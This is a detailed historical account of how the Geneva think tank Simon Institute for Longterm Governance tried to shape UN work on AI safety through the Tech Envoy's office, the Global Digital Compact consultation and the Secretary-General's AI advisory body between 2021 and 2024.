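# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the UN Tech Envoy's Office

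## The institute, the envoy's office and the 2022 plan to reach it

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that tries to get United Nations policy to address the risks of advanced AI. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded it in 2021. That year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy's office), a unit of the UN's permanent staff that coordinates the organisation's work on digital technology. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, has led the office since July 2022.

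The institute and the envoy's office both worked on the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The office helped to prepare it, and the institute wanted it to cover the safety of advanced AI. There are few public records of direct contact between the two, so much of this account relies on the institute's plans and what it has said about itself.

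### A think tank for catastrophic risks

Stauffer and Seifert met in 2014 as students of international relations. A year later they founded a Geneva group of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. They presented their new organisation to that movement in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021). They wanted governments and international bodies to prepare for global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters on the scale of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and to give weight to the interests of people not yet born.

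The founders named the institute after Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who studied how people decide with limited time and information. The name fits the first programme, training policymakers to think about uncertainty and rare disasters. The founders ruled out policy recommendations and public campaigns "in the foreseeable future". They gave themselves 24 months to show first results, after which their board would judge whether they had succeeded.

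Stauffer and Seifert argued for focusing on the UN because catastrophic risks cross borders, while existing organisations that shared their concerns worked mostly on national policy in the United States and Britain. Almost every government also keeps a diplomatic mission in Geneva, so the two expected contacts made there to extend to national capitals.

The Simon Institute was still working on risk governance in general when it planned to reach Gill in 2022. In its April 2022 review of its first year, it explained that it had chosen this broad approach partly to avoid being branded "too partisan", and that it was leaving specific threats such as AI or engineered pathogens to others for the time being. It narrowed its focus to AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile in a directory of digital policy organisations.

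It was also tiny, with Seifert as its only full-time employee in April 2022 and Stauffer giving it at most 60% of a working week alongside a university job. The institute had raised about 144,000 Swiss francs in its first year. It had asked EA Funds, a grantmaker within effective altruism, for about $600,000 across six proposals and received $46,000. The institute said the main worry was its short record in a kind of policy work where mistakes can do harm.

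Larger grants followed. EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a reference page on the movement's discussion site, lists $820,000 from the Future Fund as of July 2022. The Future Fund was the philanthropic fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund records $381,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy recommended the largest grant, $1,461,194 over two years for general support, and filed it under risks from advanced AI. Together these come to about $2.66 million, nearly all of it from donors who already shared the founders' concerns.

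### What the Tech Envoy's office could do

The office usually traces its origin to the declaration that member states adopted in September 2020 for the UN's 75th anniversary. Its self-description, reproduced in Devex's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, opens with their pledge to "improve digital cooperation". But Guterres had already decided to appoint an envoy. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* reported that he promised in the roadmap, published in June 2020, to appoint an envoy in 2021 who would advise the UN's senior leadership. He was creating the post on his own authority, and the declaration gave it political backing.

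Guterres dismissed the first envoy, Fabrizio Hochschild, after a yearlong investigation into allegations of sexual harassment, as Lederer reported in *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims*. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, a senior UN official, stood in until Guterres announced Gill's appointment on 10 June 2022.

Gill knew the UN well. The United Nations' announcement, *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology*, outlines his career. He joined India's diplomatic service in 1992 and worked largely on disarmament and strategic technology, ending as ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018. In 2017 and 2018 he helped secure agreed recommendations on AI in lethal autonomous weapons. He then ran the staff of Guterres's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, whose work led to the Roadmap. When Guterres chose him,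 he was heading a research project on AI and digital health at Geneva's Graduate Institute, where Stauffer had once done forecasting research. The two may have met, though nothing on record shows it.

An envoy can convene people, advise the Secretary-General and prepare material for negotiators. In 2021 the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology supported eight roundtables with more than 100 governments, UN bodies, companies and civil society groups, according to its submission *Implementation of Outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2021). By October of that year it had begun work on the proposal for a Compact. In the submission, the office's staff described their role inside the UN as an "informal coordinating" one. They had no authority over the agencies that run the UN's technology programmes.

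Gill acknowledged these limits in a February 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023). He called the envoy a "focal point" and a "single window" for outsiders who find the UN bewildering. The Compact itself was up to member states. Sweden and Rwanda would lead the talks as co-facilitators, first through about six months of consultations and then through a negotiation between governments. Guterres could suggest topics and had included AI among his suggestions, but Gill thought it was too early to speculate about the Compact's content.

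So even a very successful meeting with Gill could not have put a sentence into the Compact. It might have put an idea into a background paper, or into the Secretary-General's own proposals, where diplomats would come across it. (The office has since become the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with a broader mandate and with Gill still at its head.)

### The opening in Our Common Agenda

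The Compact began as one of dozens of proposals in the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda*, which Guterres published in September 2021. In their anniversary declaration, member states had asked him for recommendations, and he responded with a programme for reforming international cooperation. A "Summit of the Future" was to take up the programme in 2023, but it was later postponed to 2024.

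Two parts of the report mattered to the institute. In the part on major risks, Guterres wrote that some threats to humanity are "even existential". He called for better definitions of such risks and proposed a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years. In the part on digital technology, he proposed the Compact, mainly to address internet access, personal data, human rights online and misleading content. He brought up AI in the last sentence, suggesting that the Compact could also promote regulation to keep AI in line with "shared global values".

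The passage on existential risk lists nuclear weapons, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to people. It mentions technological advances in general but not AI. Anyone who wanted the UN to treat advanced AI as a possible catastrophe had to connect AI to existential risk themselves, which is roughly what the institute set out to do.

Guterres had gone further than people in the institute's circles expected. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, finm and ab (2021) wrote on the movement's forum that the report signalled "unexpectedly strong interest from the UN". In its April 2022 review, the institute credited the wording to the philosopher Toby Ord and to staff of two older organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, who had personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office.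 The institute claimed that the same office had since "solicited" its help in developing the agenda. No UN document confirms this, but the institute's later work with UN bodies makes an invitation of this kind plausible.

### The July 2022 plan

Gill took up his post in mid-July 2022. That same month the institute finished the second version of its strategy for Our Common Agenda, with tasks running to the summer of 2023. In the Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (2022) it counted 69 proposals in Guterres's report, found 15 of them relevant to the long-term future and gave priority to seven. (Three months earlier it had counted 17 relevant ones, and it did not explain the change.)

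The institute said it was spending its effort here because there were unusually many openings and because new UN reports, offices and agreements tend to last, so whatever got into them early could shape policy for decades. It was cautious about the prospects. No country had come forward to champion the agenda, and Russia had complained that "selected elites" might set the summit's programme. A similar report by the previous Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, had drawn little attention from member states in 2013.

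Two of the seven priorities were summits, and it was too early to plan much for them. For the other five, the institute listed a contact person, tasks and a level of resources.

| Proposal | Contact | Resources | Main planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism | UN University, Geneva | High | Two draft papers, a briefing and a report on the safe governance of advanced AI |
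| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | Secretary-General's executive office, New York | High | Two papers through the UN's disaster risk office |
| Global Digital Compact | Amandeep Singh Gill, New York | Low to medium | One submission on AI risks and one meeting with Gill |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Secretary-General's executive office, Geneva | Low to medium | Part in one consultation and a one-page guide |
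| Envoy for Future Generations | Secretary-General's executive office, Geneva | Low | Still open |

The institute's goal for the Compact was "input on transformative AI safety". Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The institute also planned to have researchers from Cambridge and from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then in Oxford, help draft and review the submission, and to coordinate any others from the same field. It listed diplomatic support as "TBD".

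The labels give a clear ranking but no budget or working hours. The ranking reflects the "opportunity for direct impact" that the institute saw in both the advisory board and the global risk report, whereas it saw the Compact as an "opportunity to repeat similar messages". Guterres had asked the board, led by former heads of state and government, for ideas on reforming global governance. It is separate from the AI advisory body he appointed in 2023. Stauffer had formal access to the board as a research fellow at the UN University's policy centre. The institute had no such arrangement with the Tech Envoy's office. It planned to send its submission through a consultation, for which the UN had published a guide, and ask for a meeting.

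The planned report on governing advanced AI was meant for the board, not for Gill, so the Tech Envoy's office was a secondary target in 2022 even on AI. Putting the board first was probably sensible for an organisation of two people, since the Compact was two years off and the board was already at work.

The route through the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which helps countries prepare for hazards, produced far more. It began with an online workshop that the institute ran with the Cambridge centre in its first year, after which the disaster office said it wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. The July plan included a study of these risks with the disaster office and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. It also included a paper on existential risk and fast technological change for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's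 2015 agreement on disaster risk. Digital Watch's profile lists two finished works that match: a thematic study for the review, which it describes as the first UN report on its subject, and *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, written jointly with the disaster office. Both discuss AI. "First UN report" sounds like the institute's own phrase and deserves some caution, but joint authorship with a UN body is a firmer sign of access than anything on record with Gill.

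The institute completed one of the plan's two tasks on the Compact by sending its submission in 2023. No public record shows that it completed the other, a meeting with Gill. *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, the institute's submission, offers the best available evidence because it lists those consulted. The list includes members of standard-setting bodies, the UN Development Programme, a member of staff at the UN's humanitarian office and the team behind a planned UN Futures Lab, but neither Gill nor anyone from his office. This is weak evidence that no meeting had happened by then, as a short courtesy call might not have counted as a consultation, and UN officials hold many meetings that nobody announces. A meeting could also have taken place later.

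### Doubts about the UN route

The April 2022 review drew a long critical comment on the effective altruism forum before the July plan existed. The critic, whom the institute's reply addresses as Nuño, asked whether the UN matters. His starting assumption was that it is "decidedly mediocre and not that relevant". He pointed out that New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, came about outside the UN, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has a very small budget. He also doubted that the main risks need the whole world's cooperation. He thought humanity might be in a decent position if just the United States, China and perhaps Britain avoided an AI arms race.

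He also could not tell what the institute had added, because it worked almost entirely through collaborations. He asked for its counterfactual value (what would have been lost without it) and its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result according to what each partner adds on average. He wanted at least a rough estimate of how much better Our Common Agenda would turn out if the institute got the $4 million or so it was seeking. He still thought a grant made "a lot of sense" as a bet with a small chance of a large benefit. He later wrote that he did not think he had been exactly wrong, but that he had set an "inhuman" bar for people running a young organisation.

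The institute sent a short, friendly reply. It thanked him for "very reasonable critiques" and said that it had meant to answer in depth but kept finding better uses of its time. By then it had secured about two years of funding. It pointed him to its blog and conceded that he might "understandably remain on the fence".

When Gill faced much the same scepticism in the Carnegie Council interview, he replied that the UN is slow because every state has a say, and that it is the only forum where every state does. This is a good argument for the UN's legitimacy, but it barely addresses the critic's point about results.

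Credit is a harder problem, especially for the Compact. When the institute brought diplomats and biosecurity researchers together for a dinner in 2021, it could report that one grantmaker would have paid about $50,000 for an event that cost the institute $6,000 to $7,000. It would have no comparable figure for a submission to an open consultation. And if the institute got its allies to send similar messages, as it planned to, it would be even harder to credit the institute for any trace of those messages in the final text.

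## The institute's 2023 submission on AI and the Secretary-General's proposals

The Simon Institute sent its ideas for the Compact to a public consultation that the Tech Envoy's office ran until 30 April 2023. In May, Guterres published his own proposals, and several of them resemble the institute's. But many others were asking for the same things, and he had probably finished most of his text before the consultation closed.

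### A consultation open to anyone

The UN Office of the Envoy on Technology announced the consultation on 10 May 2022 in *Global Digital Compact* (2022), an email to the chair of an advisory group at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. The United Nations' guide *Contribute to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) sets out the rules. Anyone could contribute, alone or for an organisation, by filling in an online form available only in English. Contributors chose from seven topics in Our Common Agenda, including the regulation of AI. On each topic, the office wanted principles that everyone should follow and commitments to put them into practice. It put the answers on a searchable public dashboard and posted longer papers separately. UN staff would then compile the material, add their own research and present the result to member states.

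*The Global Digital Compact* (Komaitis, 2024), a review for the body that manages Australia's .au web addresses, counted 178 written inputs, one of them a duplicate. Coalitions of different kinds of organisations sent the most, followed by universities and think tanks. Few came from poorer countries. No African government sent its own paper, nor did any company from Africa or South America.

The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists the longer papers, including those from the institute, the United States, China, Amnesty International, Google, Meta and the LEGO Group. Correa, Danish and colleagues (2023) were wary of this openness. Their paper for an organisation of developing countries, *The Global Digital Compact*, called for safeguards to stop the big technology companies from using the process to promote their business interests.

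The co-facilitators, the Swedish and Rwandan ambassadors, also held eight themed meetings in the first half of 2023. One of them was on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. They summarized the meetings and the wider consultation in a three-page letter, which the United Nations (2023) published on 1 September. In a four-sentence paragraph on AI, the ambassadors called it "another key issue" for the Compact, saw a need for a common understanding of its risks, and noted that contributors had mentioned regulation, standards and guardrails. Almost any of the papers on AI could have prompted that paragraph.

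Komaitis complained that the letter did not do justice to the specific issues people had raised. He had sent in a paper himself, so he was not a neutral judge, but he was right about AI. The letter left out the proposals for audits and for a system for reporting accidents.

### The institute's case for focusing on foundation models

The institute prepared its submission over about six months. It held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, diplomats, companies, international officials and civil society groups. It reported that AI governance had come up in them as an important subject for the Compact. Its staff then read the submissions the UN had received by 31 January 2023 and tried to write a "maximally complementary" one, covering what the others had left out.

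The idea was sensible, but the institute acted on it too early. Only 12 papers on the UN's list date from January 2023 or earlier, and most of the rest arrived in April. The institute may also have had answers from the online form to read, but it still could not have known what most contributors would ask for.

The Simon Institute focused on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It used ChatGPT, then a few months old, as its example. It explained that developers grow these systems more than they design them. Adding computing power gives a model new abilities, but nobody can predict which ones. Engineers cannot tell how a model reaches its conclusions, and they have no reliable way to make it act on human values, a difficulty known as the alignment problem.

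The institute's main argument was that bias, surveillance, misinformation, loss of privacy and inequality had the same two causes as the danger that AI might one day escape human control. The first was weak accountability: a handful of large companies built the most advanced models, individual countries struggled to regulate them, and it was hard to establish who was liable when a model caused harm. The second was a lack of interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a model. People who worried about problems such as bias and surveillance tended to see them as separate from the danger of losing control of AI, but if the causes were the same, campaigners on all these issues could back the same remedies.

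This argument was a clever way to build a coalition at the UN, because few diplomats would have taken up the cause of runaway AI in early 2023, but many already cared about discrimination and privacy. It goes too far as an account of causes, however. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may understand its system well, and a company can grow rich at everyone else's expense with a fully transparent model. Better interpretability would help most with the institute's main concern, models that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

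The submission never uses the words "existential" or "catastrophic", although the institute's 2022 plan had called for input on "transformative AI safety". Its closest reference to such risks is a remark that experts worry AI could undermine human control over critical infrastructure and "manipulate the human psyche".

### Four principles and four requests

The office had asked for principles and commitments, and the institute supplied four of each. Its first principle was the argument about shared causes, and it concluded from this that the Compact should promote reliable interpretability tools. It also wanted the Compact to balance expert advice with a say for ordinary citizens, and to establish accountability for foundation models. The last principle was "risk-informed development", a UN Development Programme approach in which countries plan for the hazards that growth may bring. The institute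 combined this with work at Oxford on differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

The requests were more concrete:

- **Expertise.** The UN should pay for experts from low- and middle-income countries to spend time in AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. A planned UN Futures Lab should hire people to forecast what AI will be able to do, as the research group Epoch does.
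- **Audits.** Independent auditors should check advanced AI systems, and an international forum should coordinate them. The model was the Regulatory Cooperation Forum at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where experienced nuclear regulators help newer ones. Most AI auditing was then going on in the United States and Britain.
- **Incidents.** Governments and companies should share reports of harm from AI publicly and in compatible formats. People who work on advanced AI should have whistleblowing rights.
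- **Standards.** Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization should develop safety standards that work together across borders, without having to be identical.

The institute proposed a role for the Tech Envoy's office only in the last of these, saying it could use its "convening and discursive power" to get countries to cooperate on standards. The suggestion was modest and realistic, given the office's limited powers. The institute also said standard-setters could learn from Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, but wrongly described it as a set of hard-coded rules. Anthropic uses the method to train a model to criticise and revise its own answers in light of written principles.

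### What Guterres proposed

Secretary-General Guterres's 2021 plan for the Compact had one sentence on AI. In the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), he named AI as one of three areas that needed urgent cooperation. He wrote that companies were racing to sell AI before its outputs were "explainable and reliable", and that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than a chatbot.

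The Secretary-General wanted governments and industry to launch a joint research effort to make AI safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. He also wanted governments to consider requiring that a minimum share of AI investment go to governance and alignment, and to consider banning uses that cannot be justified under human rights law. He proposed an advisory body that would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies, academics and civil society to compare the rules emerging around the world.

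Another submission from the same field helps show which of these ideas were already common. The Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) gives the views of 41 people from 25 organisations, including DeepMind, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In March 2023 the organisers collected 224 ideas through a survey, had the participants vote and comment on them, and discussed the results in a group call.

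| Simon Institute request | Guterres's brief (United Nations) | Future of Life Institute group |
|---|---|---|
| AI scholarships and forecasters | Partial match: more expertise for regulators, but no AI scholarships or forecasters | Staff and training for regulators; AI monitoring by the Futures Lab |
| International forum for AI auditors | Missing: audits come up only in guidelines to be agreed with industry | Independent audits, but no forum for auditors |
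| Incident sharing and whistleblowing rights | Partial match: reports of harm and shared lessons, but no common format or whistleblowing rights | AI accident database; whistleblower protection |
| Interoperable safety standards | Match, but as a task for the new advisory body | Interoperable risk frameworks |

Guterres's ideas on expertise were a little closer to the institute's than the table suggests. In the same United Nations brief, he raised the idea of a Digital Cooperation Fellowship, possibly modelled on the UN's training scheme for young disarmament diplomats. But he meant it to widen participation in the Compact, and it was not about AI.

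The Secretary-General proposed that the advisory body look at how safety and ethical standards could fit together, which is close to what the institute had wanted the Tech Envoy's office to promote. He gave the office no role in standards. Two of the main standard-setting bodies had also sent papers to the consultation, so the institute was not alone in raising the subject.

Guterres's proposals match the institute's first principle most closely. The institute had asked for interpretability tools and for models that act on human values, and Guterres included both aims in his research effort. The Future of Life Institute's group had asked for much the same, with explainable systems and more money for safety research. Guterres did not adopt the institute's focus on foundation models, a term that does not appear in his proposals on AI.

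The auditors' forum was the institute's most distinctive request. It had no equivalent in the group submission, and Guterres did not propose it. Everything he did propose that resembles the institute's list also resembles the group's, as one would expect if his staff were drawing on ideas in general circulation. If the forum had been in the brief, it would have been fairly good evidence that someone at the UN in New York had read the institute's paper.

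### Why the overlap proves little

The timing also makes direct influence unlikely. The official UN text of the brief is dated 25 April 2023, five days before the consultation closed. The UN lists the institute's paper under April without giving a day. If it arrived early in the month, Guterres's staff could have read it in time, but many people work on a document of this kind, and the staff would have had little room to add new ideas.

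The office was also late in putting online a paper from a coalition of internet rights groups. On 16 June, weeks after the brief came out, its staff apologised to the coalition for the delay and promised to give the paper "due consideration" (UN Office of the Envoy on Technology, *Update on our input to the Global Digital Compact submitted last April*, 2023). That could still help with the negotiation ahead, but it was too late to influence the brief.

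The institute might have conveyed its ideas earlier. Guterres wrote that he had drawn on more than a year of consultations, and international officials had attended the institute's workshops. One of these officials could have passed a point on to New York, though no public document records this.

The institute cannot take credit for the advisory body either, because Guterres was returning to a promise he had made almost three years earlier, in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The institute's submission suggested adding citizens' assemblies to a "UN AI Experts Board", which it called the "UN AI Ethics Board" a few pages later, and referred to this board as if it already existed or was on its way. It probably meant the body promised in the Roadmap. The Future of Life Institute group explicitly traced the idea to the Roadmap and supported it.

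The group submission is not a fully independent comparison, because Konrad Seifert took part for the Simon Institute. Some of the agreement between the two papers may come from Seifert making the same points in both. Such repetition would fit the institute's 2022 plan to repeat its messages and coordinate with allies. Both papers, for instance, give the Futures Lab a role in tracking AI, but it is unclear whether Seifert suggested this to the group, because participants could give their views anonymously.

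The institute may still have had more influence than one contributor among 178 would usually have, since few specialists in AI governance took part in the consultation. The organisers received 34 responses on the subject. Just over half of the respondents had not heard of the Compact process before, and the same number did not plan to make a submission. Some said they had no staff to spare or could not tell what effect a submission would have. By making one, a small think tank could at least add to the number of people asking for AI safety.

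In the passage of the brief closest to the founders' original concern, Guterres asked member states to consider a fund for research and preparedness on the "existential risks" that ungoverned AI could bring. He credited the idea to the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, which the institute had put first in its 2022 plan and to which Stauffer had access. If the institute influenced the brief, it more likely did so through the board than through the consultation. But no public document shows who first suggested the fund, and the board had many other advisers.

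## The AI advisory body and the negotiation of the Compact, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 the Tech Envoy's office became the secretariat of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the AI advisory body), the expert group that Guterres had promised in 2020. The office could not decide what went into the Compact, but this role let it influence the ideas member states considered when they wrote it. The Simon Institute commented on the body's first report and then on the first draft of the Compact. Member states made hardly any of the changes the institute asked for.

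### How the office ran the advisory body

In August 2023, two months before the body had any members, the office asked the public for papers of about 2,000 words. Its staff set the themes in the United Nations' *Call for Papers*: which issues most needed global governance, what governments and others were already doing, and which models might suit AI. In *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance from the UN*, Leong (2023) shared the request on the effective altruism forum, where the institute's staff could easily have seen it. Some groups published their submissions, such as ECNL's *Our vision for global AI governance*, but no public record shows one from the institute.

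Guterres convened the advisory body on 26 October 2023 for 12 months. According to the United Nations, he chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. Carme Artigas of Spain and James Manyika of Google were the co-chairs. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), reprints its terms of reference. These provided for a small secretariat in the Tech Envoy's office, funded by donors, and a "member Secretary". Gill is on the list of members, so he presumably held this seat.

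Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's donors, was also a member of the body. He is the most direct known link between the two, but he has funded many organisations that worry about AI, and no document shows him passing on the institute's ideas.

### The interim report and its critics

The body published its interim report on 21 December 2023. The members listed the jobs that somebody should do, without addressing which institutions the world needed. According to a United Nations press release, these jobs included regularly assessing the state of AI, aligning safety standards, coordinating the response to emergencies and developing binding rules on accountability. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, pointed out that the members had produced the thirty-page report only two months after the body was formed.

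The office then collected comments through an online form. According to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, its staff treated every submission as public and could contact the people who sent them. They also sought comments from other international organisations, including the OECD (2024). In *Help the UN design global governance structures for AI*, posted on the effective altruism forum, Wiaterek (2024) urged readers to take part, calling it a "unique opportunity" to shape the UN's thinking.

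The institute did respond, and a later forum post, *Have your say on the future of AI regulation*, links to the reply on its website. It is unknown whether the institute also used the form or whether anyone at the office read the reply. The body counted more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, but its final report does not name them. The body also held "deep dives" with more than 500 experts. The published list of these sessions gives only dates and topics, which included agriculture, faith, children, standards, and peace and security. None of the sessions was specifically about the safety of advanced AI, although one on "open-source and technology direction" may have touched on it.

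The office also ran a survey for the body in May 2024, which gives some idea of how far other experts shared the institute's concerns. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries, mostly through the networks of the office and the body's members. They rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm might get worse within 18 months, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Damage to the integrity of information and the use of AI by states in armed conflict both scored above 4. "Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", the item closest to the institute's fear of losing control, came last among respondents from the UN's Western group, at 2.95, and second to last among everyone else, at 3.28.

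An 18-month horizon counts against a danger that many people expect to arrive later. Still, the office would have found little in these answers to make it put loss of control at the top of the UN's agenda. (It is interesting that people outside the Western group worried about it more, since critics often dismiss it as a preoccupation of rich countries.)

Outside critics disagreed about how the body had erred. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, accused it of "a false balance between risks and opportunities" in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024). It accepted that AI was useful for navigation, translation and drug development, but thought the body had oversold the benefits. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, researchers in Oxford asked the body to give existential risk a more prominent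 place or, failing that, to acknowledge that some risks from AI call for much more caution than others.

In the final report, the members wrote that they had met people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared extinction. They said they did not know which was more likely, so they would concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. This was a reasonable way to keep 39 members in agreement, but it hardly addresses AlgorithmWatch's complaint about the benefits and harms of AI already in use.

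### Seven recommendations and no new agency

The body published its final report in September 2024, with seven recommendations:

1. An independent scientific panel, to report every year on what AI can do and on its opportunities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue, held twice a year, for governments and other parties.
3. A standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and find the gaps.
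4. A network of centres offering training, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for countries that cannot get these things otherwise.
6. A global framework for the data used to train AI.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the rest.

The terms of reference had invited detailed proposals for a new international agency. The members decided against one for the time being, and Artigas explained in GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI* that they thought existing frameworks would do. But they also said that AI systems that nobody could control, contain or trace to an owner might change their minds, as might signs of "superintelligence". They thought a global mechanism might eventually be needed to formalise "red lines", and warned that waiting for a threat to appear could mean responding too late.

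Global Partners Digital (2024), a human rights organisation, thought the body had its priorities in the wrong order and wanted the UN to build its capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping countries get access to AI. It also worried that the body had placed most of its new processes in a single office, which would build on the Tech Envoy's office and probably be based in New York.

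The report partly answers the second point, since the members wanted the AI office to be small and to borrow staff from other UN agencies. But Gill sat on the body and his staff served it, so they had an obvious interest in its seventh recommendation. The recommendation may still be right, though their interest is a good reason to look for support from people who have no stake in it.

### The ambassadors take over

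By then the office no longer ran the process for the Compact. It had organised a consultation open to anyone in 2023, and governments began to negotiate in 2024. CircleID's *The Global Digital Compact and the Future of Digital Governance* (2024) dates this change to the zero draft, the first full text. The co-facilitators were now Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, which had replaced Rwanda. They had circulated a list of possible elements in late February, and the technology industry's Project DISCO expected the part on AI to draw on the advisory body.

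The body had good opportunities to supply that part. It presented its interim report to member states on 12 January and updated them on 25 March and 22 April, according to the list of meetings in its final report. The co-facilitators released the zero draft on 1 April, a week after the March update. So the office had given up control of the text while its secretariat was still briefing the people who would negotiate it.

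In the draft, the co-facilitators proposed a scientific panel on AI that would report every six months and issue early warnings when necessary. They also proposed a yearly global dialogue that would include experts from governments' AI safety institutes, and an AI fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. At the end, they recommended a permanent office in the Secretariat to coordinate digital and emerging technology, similar to what the Tech Envoy's office later became.

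DFRLab's *The GDC zero draft* (2024) called the text "a serious proposal" but criticised it for risking duplication by ignoring two decades of work by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. In its critique, South Centre (2024), an organisation of developing countries, asked for more on the concentration of power in the digital economy and on public ownership of core infrastructure.

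### The institute's response to the zero draft

The Simon Institute wrote a seven-page response to the draft, which SebastianSchmidt (2024) summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 April in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. The institute praised the draft for going beyond vague principles and proposing four new bodies or mechanisms, probably the panel, the dialogue, the fund and the coordinating office. It also liked the draft's emphasis on using what already existed.

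It then identified four gaps. The co-facilitators had treated AI as a single technology instead of distinguishing narrow systems, built for one kind of task, from advanced ones. They had set no red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which the risks would be unacceptable. They had not credited the Global South for its large part in the supply chains behind AI. They had also not explained where and how countries would make decisions about AI together.

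The first of these was the most useful politically. Many developing countries want more access to AI and may suspect that safety rules will limit it. If the strictest rules applied only to advanced systems, countries could share everything else more freely. The institute itself argued that the distinction would help balance safety against access. The point about supply chains could appeal to the same governments. As in 2023, the institute was trying to give diplomats with other priorities a reason to care about advanced AI.

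The institute's timing was also better than in 2023, because there was now a text to amend. The co-facilitators took comments until 18 April, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*, and produced revisions in May and June. There is no public record of whether the institute met them or their staff, or sent its response by the deadline.

### What member states adopted

The revisions gave more weight to the concerns of developing countries. Digital Watch's copy shows that in May the co-facilitators added a line near the start about countries with "pressing development needs and limited resources". By the second revision, on 26 June, they had added that closing the digital divides would take "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation", a phrase that largely means money in UN negotiations.

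According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, more than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline, near the end of the negotiations. At the summit, Russia and five other states tried to add a paragraph against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The attempt failed, and on 22 September 2024 member states adopted the Compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future.

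The table compares the institute's four requests from 2023 and its four points from 2024 with the advisory body's final recommendations and the adopted Compact. Most of the paragraph numbers refer to the commitments in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*.

| The institute's point | Advisory body's final report | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|
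| Separate narrow from advanced AI (2024) | Partial: uncontrollable systems or "superintelligence" could justify a stronger institution | Missing: paragraphs 55 and 56 treat AI as one category |
| Red lines (2024) | Partial: a possible task for a later global mechanism | Missing: the nearest is "robust human oversight" in 55(d) |
| Credit for the Global South in supply chains (2024) | Partial: minerals and training data come from all over the world | Missing: 55(c) offers help to build capacity, and 56(a) promises "balanced geographic representation" on the panel |
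| Where countries will make decisions (2024) | Partial: a dialogue for discussion, with formal steps left to member states | Partial: 56(b) starts a dialogue within the UN, but gives it no power to decide |
| AI scholarships and forecasters (2023) | Close match: fellowships at universities or technology companies, and yearly reports on capabilities | Partial: capacity-building in 55(c), and assessments of risks and opportunities in 56(a) |
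| International forum for AI auditors (2023) | Missing | Missing: 55(d) promotes transparency and accountability in general |
| Incident sharing and whistleblowing rights (2023) | Partial: voluntary sharing of serious incidents, but no whistleblowing rights | Missing |
| Interoperable safety standards (2023) | Match: the standards exchange | Match: a call for standards bodies to work together on interoperable standards that uphold safety |

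The clearest sign of the institute's influence would be something that it asked for in April 2024, that was missing from the zero draft and that appeared in the adopted text. None of its four points meets all three conditions. The dialogue partly addresses the question about decisions, but it was already in the zero draft when the institute complained. The call for common standards, the one request from 2023 that the Compact clearly meets, was also already in the zero draft.

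The text became weaker on safety. The adopted paragraph on the panel does not include six-monthly reports or early warning. The paragraph on the dialogue refers to governments and "all relevant" stakeholders, with no special place for AI safety institutes.

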